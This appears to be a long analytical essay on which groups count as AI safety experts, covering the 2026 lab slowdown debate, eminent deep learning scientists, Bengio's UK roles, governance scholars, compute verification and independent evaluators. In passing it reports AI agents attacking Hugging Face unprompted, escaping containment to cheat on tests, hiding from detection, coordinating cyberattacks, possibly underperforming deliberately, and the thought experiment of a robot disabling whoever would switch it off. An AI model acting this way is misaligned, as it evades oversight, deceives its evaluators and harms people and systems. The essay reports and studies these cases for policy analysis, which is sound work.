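In the summer of 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this work deliberately. The signatories included leading alignment researchers, but also the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, whose job is to make models more capable.

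The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which a person could support without wanting to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote of a "possible need" for coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to slow down to survive. Both signed the statement, so it is better evidence of a shared policy aim than of shared causal beliefs.

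On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that their safety work could not withstand the competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He did not call the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

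Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two current employees also agreed with Coxon, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, not alignment. Defining experts by research topic would therefore exclude him, even though his was the year's most widely read warning from inside a company. He would have counted as an expert under a definition based on employer, but only until he resigned.

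Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed a slowdown, while President Trump rejected one and Beijing called the warnings fearmongering.

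Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Belrose had similarly objected to McLean that researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models during a pause. By 2026 models were strong enough to cheat, deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so this objection was much weaker. Someone could oppose a pause in 2023 and support one in 2026 without changing their mind about how alignment research works.

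### Whether the warnings serve business

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote the essay, and many readers were suspicious. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argued that existential risk served as marketing for the company and that the proposed slowdown would protect it from competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation in 2025. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, argued that decades of talk about extinction had distracted regulators from the harms AI already causes and left its developers largely unchecked.

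Karpf (2026) makes a more careful case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but observes that he was not worried enough to delay the share sale and that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. A law requiring all companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than Anthropic. Karpf contrasts this with former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's idea that the agency could hold AI companies liable for the harm their products do.

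Some evidence counts against the cruder charge that the warnings are marketing. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about AI long before companies sold chatbots, so the companies' commercial interests cannot have created the belief. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon, who denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, left two months before his stock options would have vested. Telling future shareholders that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product would also be odd marketing. Trent counts Hubinger's remark as part of the sales pitch, but if reassurance and alarm both sell the product, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

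Both sides can find support in Anthropic's later conduct. The company went public in November, and on November 30 Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using any new model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones. Six weeks is a real sacrifice when the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, though outsiders have to take Amodei's word for the original schedule.

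Karpf's narrower charge still holds. A conflict of interest does not make a warning false, and this one is probably a better reason to doubt the remedies company leaders propose than to doubt the danger. They may honestly believe that AI could kill everyone and still prefer the regulations that suit them best.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Shared standards of evidence help less when only one side can see the data. Industry and academic scientists working on ozone studied the same atmosphere, but a company that owns an AI model decides who may examine it.

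This matters more for some claims than for others. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a personal estimate that he did not present as the result of secret data, so an outside researcher can dispute it on fairly equal terms. Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development depends much more on what staff see at work. Outsiders can read the companies' reports on the subject, but the companies choose what to release.

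The choice may not be neutral. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. That double standard belongs to the company's review process, and the researcher who complained about it evidently judged evidence as an academic would. Staff and outsiders may therefore agree that others should be able to repeat an experiment, but be unable to act on that when the experiment used an unreleased model.

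Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to help with this. Karpf doubts they would stay independent, because people who sit beside Anthropic's staff and do the same work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there.

Without such access, an outside researcher has to decide how far to trust the person reporting the result, which is easier with a friend or former colleague. The field's closeness, which its critics blame for groupthink, therefore also helps researchers judge results that they could check against open data in other fields. A researcher in another city who knows nobody at the companies lacks both the data and the personal ties.

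## Bengio, Hinton and other eminent deep learning scientists

People who cannot check a company's evidence often turn to scientists who helped to invent the technology, such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

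Eminent deep learning scientists such as Hinton and Bengio are hard to place among AI safety experts because they earned their authority by building AI rather than studying its dangers. Hinton was 75 and Bengio 59 when they began to warn the public that AI might cause human extinction, a fear their fellow pioneer LeCun thinks is nonsense. Neither Hinton nor Bengio entered the field through the forums, student groups and fellowships that produced many alignment researchers, yet politicians probably know their names better than those of anyone who did. In a February 2026 debate on superintelligence, a member of the House of Lords cited the second International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence commissioned by the British government. According to Westminster Brief, the peer mentioned the report's 100 experts from 30 countries, and then that its chair, Bengio, was one of the three scientists,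 along with Hinton and LeCun, often credited with founding modern AI.

### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton has long been pessimistic about AI. In Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* article *The Doomsday Invention*, he tells Nick Bostrom that political systems will use it to terrorise people. But he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google.

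Hinton changed his mind because of a technical advantage that digital neural networks have over brains. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then pool their changes to those strengths, so every copy learns what any of them has learned. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to pass on knowledge slowly through language. Hinton had assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it better. By early 2023 he suspected that digital networks already had the better way of learning. In December 2024 he told the BBC that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years was 10 to 20 percent.

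Bengio's views changed at about the same time. He signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might be a few years or decades away. In an essay that August, he described how hard it is psychologically for AI researchers to accept that their life's work could end in catastrophe. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a safer kind of AI.

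Hinton and Bengio's agreement with alignment researchers is stronger evidence than the agreement of those researchers' former students. Both men had good reasons to resist the conclusion that AI is dangerous, which reflected badly on their life's work, and neither needed to accept it to get a job. But they did not discover the danger independently. Bostrom and others had been making the arguments for years, and Hinton and Bengio, who had heard at least some of them, came to agree late and reluctantly.

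### LeCun's dissent

LeCun won the same prize and had much the same training. He worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and with Bengio at Bell Labs in the 1990s, and ran AI research at Facebook, now Meta, from 2013.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In their view, people have that desire because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Stuart Russell of Berkeley replied in a Facebook discussion that a machine needs no such desire to be dangerous. If a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it can disable a person who might switch it off on the way, then its best plan includes doing so.

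LeCun answered that only incompetent designers would build a robot this way and leave themselves no means of adding new rules when it misbehaved. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people could correct a machine that behaves badly. LeCun expects people to notice the problem and fix it, as engineers have done with aircraft, while Russell worries about a machine capable enough to stop them.

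In June 2023 LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. In the debate and afterwards, LeCun relied more on the argument that current systems are weak. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." and that the best models were less intelligent than a house cat.

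That part of the argument has held up poorly. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, all of which is beyond a cat's abilities. The incidents are weaker evidence in the argument over motives. Agents that break out of a test to do well on it behave much more like Russell's coffee robot than like a would-be dictator, which counts against LeCun's view that a machine without ambition is safe. But people did discover what the agents had done and could respond, as LeCun would expect.

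LeCun's dissent also makes it harder to define who counts as an expert. If eminence in deep learning qualifies Bengio and Hinton, it also qualifies LeCun, and the group then no longer shares a causal belief about where the danger comes from. Including only the eminent scientists who are worried produces agreement by excluding those who disagree.

### Does building AI make someone a good judge of its risks?

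The best case for listening to these scientists is that some of the disputed questions are about deep learning. Someone who didn't know how networks store and share what they learn could not have thought of Hinton's argument about pooled learning, and would have trouble judging it. The answer to Bengio's question about why agents cheat depends partly on what training rewards. These scientists also spent decades on methods that most of their colleagues had given up on, and then saw those methods succeed. That probably gives them some sense of which obstacles are fundamental and which can be overcome with more data and computing power.

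But experts on how a technology works can still misjudge when it will change the world. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals went on hiring them. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only of analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals, insurers and regulators all influence how they work. An expert on neural networks may not know much about any of that.

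By his own account, Hinton's earlier forecast put human-level AI too far in the future, yet he also expected people to put the technology to use sooner than they did. His errors ran in both directions, so a listener can't simply adjust for a consistent bias. Bengio later judged that his own former estimate of decades or centuries was also much too long. Both men can be admired for changing their minds, but the forecasts they revised were in their own subject.

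Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent also combines several judgements: whether AI will surpass people, whether it will have dangerous goals, whether companies and governments will keep it under control, and whether everyone dies if they fail. Expertise in deep learning is relevant mostly to the first two. The third depends largely on security, economics and politics.

The scientists' statements are therefore best judged one at a time. In July 2026 Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Few people are better placed to say so, and a critic could refute the claim by showing that such a guarantee exists. In September he told AFP (2026) that "we're losing control", a claim that depends on what companies and governments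 are doing as well as on the technology. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that later in the year he wrote an open letter asking staff at frontier companies to consider leaving. Whether AI gets safer when the most worried employees leave is a question about organisations, and expertise in deep learning does not help answer it. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, for example, shared much the same alarm about Anthropic, but one left and the other stayed.

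In Collins and Evans's terms, Bengio's work at LawZero makes him a contributor to alignment research as well as to deep learning, so he would now qualify as a safety expert by research topic even without his fame. Hinton's role has mostly been public speaking.

### Bengio's overlapping roles in Britain

The British government has appointed Bengio to two roles and funded two organisations he founded. There is no evidence that he acted improperly. The question is whether anyone in government considered the appointments and the funding together.

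Ministers appointed Bengio directly as chair of the International AI Safety Report. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, runs the report's secretariat, and the writers have worked through Mila, the research institute he founded in Montreal. Mila received £200,000 for the first report, according to the notice in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The department invited no competing bids because it considered Mila the only possible supplier.

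A second contract, worth £720,000, followed in 2025 for the next report, again without competition. DSIT's notice, *International Resource* (2025), states that Bengio, as chair, would set the report's scope, choose its writers and senior advisers, manage the drafting and promote the result to policymakers. The department wanted his institute, Mila, to employ the writers because they had to be accountable to him. It also cited Mila's technical expertise and large number of deep learning researchers.

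This is a sensible way to give a chair control of a report, and it may help to keep officials out of the drafting. It also means that the department cited the contractor's close tie to the chair as a reason for the award, though such a tie would normally call for caution. The notice confirms that officials prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment. A member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish it, or at least a summary, and a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that the assessment exists. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) points out that the reply left open whether a summary would be published. The public therefore does not know which conflicts the officials considered.

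In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI under human control. The UK government described it as "guided by" an expert advisory board that included Bengio. Another member, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of OpenAI, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. OpenAI later put £5.6 million into the fund.

More than 800 applications arrived for the first round. Staff judged each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability, and asked 101 applicants for full proposals, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the winners, along with new backers who brought the fund to £27 million. One winner was LawZero, for Scientist AI, a system in which one part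 proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language. The developers train the checking part to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own goals, as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone.

In October 2026 a member of the Lords asked a further question about what part the advisory board played in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, when they had to withdraw from discussions, and how much LawZero had received. According to Kahl, the government replied that LawZero would get up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The government said nothing about declarations or withdrawals.

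The reply answers the most obvious worry, that Bengio helped to choose his own organisation. A smaller worry is that advisers who guide a fund's research focus may help to write the priorities against which an application's relevance is judged. The government published the first call for applications on the day it announced the board, so the members could have influenced the call only if officials had consulted them beforehand, which no public document confirms or rules out.

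Kahl attributes this to each procedure covering a single decision. Procurement officers look at a contract and grant reviewers look at applications, and both can do their jobs properly without anyone asking how the decisions fit together. Kahl wants each institution to consider an adviser's other roles when they bear on its own work, but does not want a global supervisor of expert appointments. This should be easy in Britain, where the AI Security Institute runs both the report's secretariat and the Alignment Project, so it could have reviewed all four arrangements and may have done so.

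The government has been more open in a similar case. Matt Clifford was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder that also backs the Alignment Project, when he decided to join Anthropic. A letter to a parliamentary committee from the science minister, McDonald (2026), lists the decisions Clifford had to stay out of and requires the agency to report every fortnight on how it applied the rules. A short statement of the same kind about the Alignment Project's advisers would have answered the Lords' question, although one would expect stricter rules for Clifford because his post was more powerful than a seat on an advisory board and Anthropic is a large company.

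Bengio may well have declared all his interests. He became chair of the report by direct ministerial appointment, and UK Parliament's *UK Soft Power Council* (2026), an answer about another body, says that the standard process for such appointments includes a declaration of interests. This isn't evidence about the Alignment Project's board.

The concern here is probably influence more than money. Bengio has a particular view of how to make AI safe, and he could shape both the report that presents the evidence to governments and the priorities of a fund that pays for research, while leading one of the projects the fund supports. Even if he is right about all of it, officials who disagreed with him would want to know how far the report, the fund and the project had been kept separate.

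### The Matthew effect

Bengio also has official roles outside Britain. He has advised the Canadian government since 2019, he sits on the European Union's scientific panel for its AI Act, and in March 2026 the members of a United Nations scientific panel elected him co-chair with the journalist Maria Ressa. These roles do not necessarily show that each institution examined the candidates and independently reached the same conclusion.

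The sociologist Robert Merton gave a reason for doubt in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). He argued that scientists who already have recognition attract more of it, while unknown ones get less than they deserve. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said they got too much of the credit for work they had done with lesser-known colleagues.

A later experiment measured something similar. For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked more than 500 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. When reviewers saw only the unknown author's name, 65 percent recommended rejection. With no name the figure was 48 percent, and with only the laureate's name it was 23 percent. Reviewers for the Alignment Project had to judge the ability of each team, so a famous founder could have helped LawZero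 without any adviser lifting a finger. (It could also have helped for the good reason that Bengio is very able.)

Appointments can build on one another in the same way. Kahl notes that when Britain named Bengio to chair the report, it presented his seat on a UN advisory board as one of his credentials. The more each body relies on earlier appointments, the less its own appointment adds to the evidence that the person is suitable. If a committee is three times as likely to appoint a suitable person as an unsuitable one, its appointment triples the odds that the person is suitable. Five such committees deciding independently multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. If the last four simply copied the first, all five together still only triple the odds.

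The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Bengio is distinguished enough that five careful committees might each have chosen him independently, and Kahl accepts that it's impossible to tell from the public record whether they did. Records of who else the committees considered, and why they preferred Bengio, would help settle the question.

The effect also distorts Haas's method of looking for members among the names that recur on delegation lists. Someone using it in AI safety would quickly find Bengio but might never find an equally knowledgeable researcher whom no government had yet appointed.

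## AI governance scholars

Governments that take a warning like Bengio's seriously still have to decide what to do about it, and much of the advice comes from governance scholars. They design international institutions, work out how existing law applies to AI, help to write standards and risk rules for companies, and study how one country could check that another is keeping an agreement. They fall into three groups:

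- Staff of specialist institutes work on AI governance full time, for example at the Centre for the Governance of AI or the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.
- University scholars of international relations and law mostly came to AI from another subject, such as nuclear deterrence or the design of international organisations.
- Policy staff at companies and general think tanks work for employers with wider interests, such as Google DeepMind or RAND, an American research organisation that philanthropists help to fund.

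Many people have belonged to more than one group. Joslyn Barnhart left an associate professorship in government to join Google DeepMind. Henry de Zoete was the British prime minister's adviser on AI and led the government's work on the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, then moved to the Oxford initiative.

### What they count as evidence

| | Governance scholars | Technical safety researchers |
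|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Politics, law, economics or government service | Machine learning, computer science or mathematics |
| **Where they publish** | Policy memos, think-tank reports, politics and law journals | Machine learning conferences, preprints, company reports, forums |
| **Good evidence** | Historical cases, legal texts, interviews, workshops | Experiments and proofs that others can check |
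| **A finished result** | A treaty draft, a recommended option, an explanation of what states did | A method that works, or a measurement |

Institute staff often write to help officials make a particular decision. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* to advise governments on how to run the international meetings that began at Bletchley. They call it a policy briefing and "not an academic research paper". For each of five design questions, such as who should host and how often to meet, they listed three or four options with their advantages and drawbacks, and recommended one or a mixture. They drew on the experience of other international bodies and on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits.

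Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether annual summits work better than six-monthly ones, so readers have to judge the reasoning and consider whose it is. The briefing calls the first two summits successful. That may be right, but de Zoete, one of its main authors, led the British work on the first summit, so an outsider would have been a better judge of their success.

Academics often want to explain rules before recommending any. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman and colleagues complained that existing scholarship was mainly descriptive or aimed at policy. They divided future research into empirical work, which would map the new rules and explain them by the power, interests and ideas of those involved, and normative work, which would assess whether the rules are just and democratic. They noted that international organisations launched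 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, slightly more than the 154 from national authorities. A technical researcher might stop at the count, but a political scientist would also want to explain why governments began to act through international bodies.

History is often the best evidence available, but it can support several lessons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The convention provides for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly made biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The paper concludes that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification. Yet the IAEA did have inspectors, and an Iranian opposition group still had to reveal Iran's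 secret nuclear work in 2002. Another reader could conclude from these cases that protecting defectors and whistleblowers matters at least as much as inspections.

### Could anyone verify a limit on training compute?

Researchers measure training compute, the calculation that goes into making a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They think this is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Whether it is practical depends on several questions that different kinds of experts study.

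Machine learning researchers are best placed to judge how much compute makes a model dangerous, but the answer is not settled. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would have states ban training above a specified amount of compute. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same compute, so any limit would have to fall over time.

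The level chosen greatly affects how hard it is to find hidden data centres. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. A hundred thousand would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁷. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its cooling equipment, and detection gets much harder below that size. Satellites could therefore help enforce the loosest of the proposed bans but would be of little use for the strictest. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

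Specialists in the chip industry can say more about tracking new chips. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and ASML alone makes the machines that print them, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Inspectors would have more trouble tracking chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

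Inspectors would also need to know what the chips in a known data centre had been doing, preferably without seeing its owner's secrets. This is a problem for computer scientists and cryptographers. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six kinds of check in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need little new technology. The other three use security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, or sensors that measure things like power use. A determined cheat could probably get round these three until engineers have done much more work.

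There has been some progress since. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on one another's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against American or Chinese state hackers.

Scholars of arms control can assess whether rivals are likely to accept limits on AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and inspections would expose both military and civilian secrets. As a fallback, they suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that keeps military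 AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

Harack would reply that cryptography lets an inspector check a secret without seeing it. The two positions are closer than they look, since Vaynman and Volpe write mostly about military uses, and Harack and colleagues also expect rules on AI weapons to stay very hard to verify. But they differ on how much a technical fix can achieve. Generals may refuse to have a method in their data centres even after a cryptographer shows that it leaks nothing.

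Even with perfect verification, an agreement could fail for political reasons. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 although IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying. Lawyers and political scientists can suggest who should inspect and what should follow a violation, but governments have to decide how much certainty they need and what they will give up for it. The technical papers mostly leave these questions out. Baker and colleagues do not cover enforcement or who should verify, and Koopmanschap and Barten set aside law, sovereignty and the response to a violation.

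### Technical AI governance

Much of this work on verification is *technical AI governance*, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Officials can use it to see where they need a rule, choose between rules, or enforce one. Reuel and colleagues count it as part of AI governance and separate it from alignment research, because it does not aim to make AI systems safer directly. For example, a chip that reports its location would help an inspector find it, but would not make a model honest.

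MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six workshop papers by its Technical Governance Team gives examples of finished results. Two researchers built a classifier that can tell from a chip's memory use and power consumption whether it is being used to train a model. Another team designed a device that keeps a coded fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that auditors can later check what the owner shows them. Naci Cankaya demonstrated that an auditor who knows the details of a developer's setup can reproduce a model's outputs exactly. Earlier methods had to accept an approximate match, which left room for cheating. Other engineers can test these results by trying to fool the classifier or repeating Cankaya's calculation, but research on the history of the IAEA can't be tested in this way.

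Robi Rahman found that developers could weaken a treaty's compute limits by spreading training across many sites, unless governments also tracked chips and supported whistleblowers.

*Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, by Soder and Wei, who organised the workshop where MIRI's team presented, says the field still lacks a consistent venue of its own. But some events bring policy and technical people together. In March 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and three think tanks gathered more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists in Washington, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). Some people have both policy and technical training. Harack, for example, has a background in international relations and semiconductor physics, and spent a decade as a software engineer.

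Reuel and colleagues warn against expecting technical tools to settle social and moral questions. They say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance.

### Who writes with whom

Author lists show how closely some of these people work together. Velasco and colleagues wrote their summit briefing before the February 2025 meeting in Paris and posted it as a preprint in January 2026. Of its thirty authors, eleven give an affiliation with Oxford University or its AI Governance Initiative, two work at Google DeepMind and five at Chinese organisations. Only Bengio and Yi Zeng are professors of computer science or AI. The table compares this author list with those of six other works, including Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a report from the same Oxford initiative.

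| Work | Authors | Also authors of the summit briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | 27 | Adan, Harack, Lall, Morse, Trager |
| Reuel and colleagues | 33 | Anderljung, Bengio, Garfinkel, Trager |
| Ziosi and colleagues | 29 | Trager, Tse |
| Baker and colleagues | 5 | None |
| Kreps and colleagues | 6 | None |
| Tallberg and colleagues | 6 | None |

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford initiative, is on all four long author lists. Three of those works came from the initiative, so the overlap partly reflects who Trager's colleagues are, and long lists overlap more easily than short ones. The summit briefing, the Harack report and the Reuel paper all state that authorship does not imply agreement with everything in them. The lists are therefore good evidence that people know one another, which matters for Cross's idea of cohesion, but poor evidence of the shared beliefs that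 Haas requires.

Tallberg and five co-authors all come from politics and law departments at two Swedish universities. Kreps and colleagues edited a collection written mostly by scholars of international security, whom RAND brought together with Perry World House, a centre for global affairs at the University of Pennsylvania. Miles Brundage is the main link to the institutes and also worked on the Harack and Baker reports. The editors hoped to strengthen ties "across intellectual communities", which suggests they thought the existing ties were weak.

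These scholars also disagree about what makes AI dangerous. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make the world more stable by shortening the time rivals spend guessing at each other's capabilities. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. James Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence and worries more about small groups getting weapons of mass destruction.

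Perry World House held a conference on similar questions in October 2025. Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* reports that participants criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined, called for more empirical social science, and preferred narrow, verifiable agreements between states to universal treaties. In a survey before the conference, they split evenly over whether international talks on the safety of civilian AI should also cover military AI. The conference took place before the AI-led attacks and calls for a slowdown in 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

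### Separate experts, or the policy arm of alignment research?

The institutes sometimes look like the policy arm of the technical community. Velasco and colleagues take it as a "foundational premise" that the summits should concentrate on the most advanced AI, and focus on how to organise them. Someone who thinks today's ordinary systems do more harm would reject that premise. The briefing also recommends giving leading AI companies a place in the main track of the summits, although two of its authors work for one.

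But understanding why a model might deceive its developers does not help anyone choose a summit host or respond when a state expels inspectors. Institute staff have knowledge of these matters that alignment researchers lack, or can get it from university colleagues. Governance work also influences alignment organisations. MIRI, one of the oldest, now drafts treaty terms, and its engineers work on classifiers and monitoring devices because a treaty would need them.

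The university scholars are much harder to describe as the policy arm of any other group. Fearon's doubts about the military effects of AGI come from decades of thought about nuclear weapons, and would still hold even if alignment researchers reported many discouraging results.

Under Haas's criteria, people who do the policy work for another group can still belong to its epistemic community, as the two State Department officials on his ozone list show. Institute staff who accept the alignment researchers' account of the danger and contribute their own skill with treaties could belong to the same community as those researchers. The security scholars would at most form a separate community, and they would first have to agree on whether a faster race makes the world safer. Tallberg and colleagues might belong to neither, because they aim to explain and judge the rules for AI without committing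 to a particular policy.

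## Independent evaluators and safety institute staff

Evaluators test AI models to find out directly what they can do and how they will behave. A limit on training compute is a rough substitute for this knowledge. METR, a non-profit, studies how well AI agents carry out long tasks and whether they act against their users' wishes, while Irregular, a company, tests models' hacking ability. Governments also employ evaluators, at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some of these evaluators come from biology or cybersecurity instead of AI.

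### From access to publication

Evaluators usually have to negotiate access with developers. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but testing a model before release, or without the filters that block dangerous requests, requires the developer's agreement. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. METR has run pilot projects with five companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company that dislikes an evaluator's results can offer less access next time.

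The evaluator then has to turn a concern into a task that can be scored. "Could this model help criminals attack a business?" is too vague to test, so testers build an imitation company network, hide something on it and count how often the model reaches it. AISI calls testing whether a model will misbehave, given the chance, "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do.

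A badly chosen task can provoke misbehaviour. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

Evaluators also have to decide how much time and computing power to allow a model during a test. Models often do better with more, and AISI found that raising the usual caps changed both the scores and how fast AI appeared to be progressing. The right cap depends on whom the test is meant to represent, because a lone criminal and a foreign government have very different budgets.

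Evaluators then have to interpret the score. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a success may not show the skill the testers meant to measure. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may have underperformed deliberately. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to check the model's reasoning for signs of this and asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Asking was sensible, but it meant that an independent finding relied partly on information from the developer.

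The last step is to agree on what to publish. On LessWrong, Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 evaluation, including details of the checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report for the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 and could then approve which non-public evidence appeared. METR still published 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so the companies evidently didn't remove everything embarrassing.

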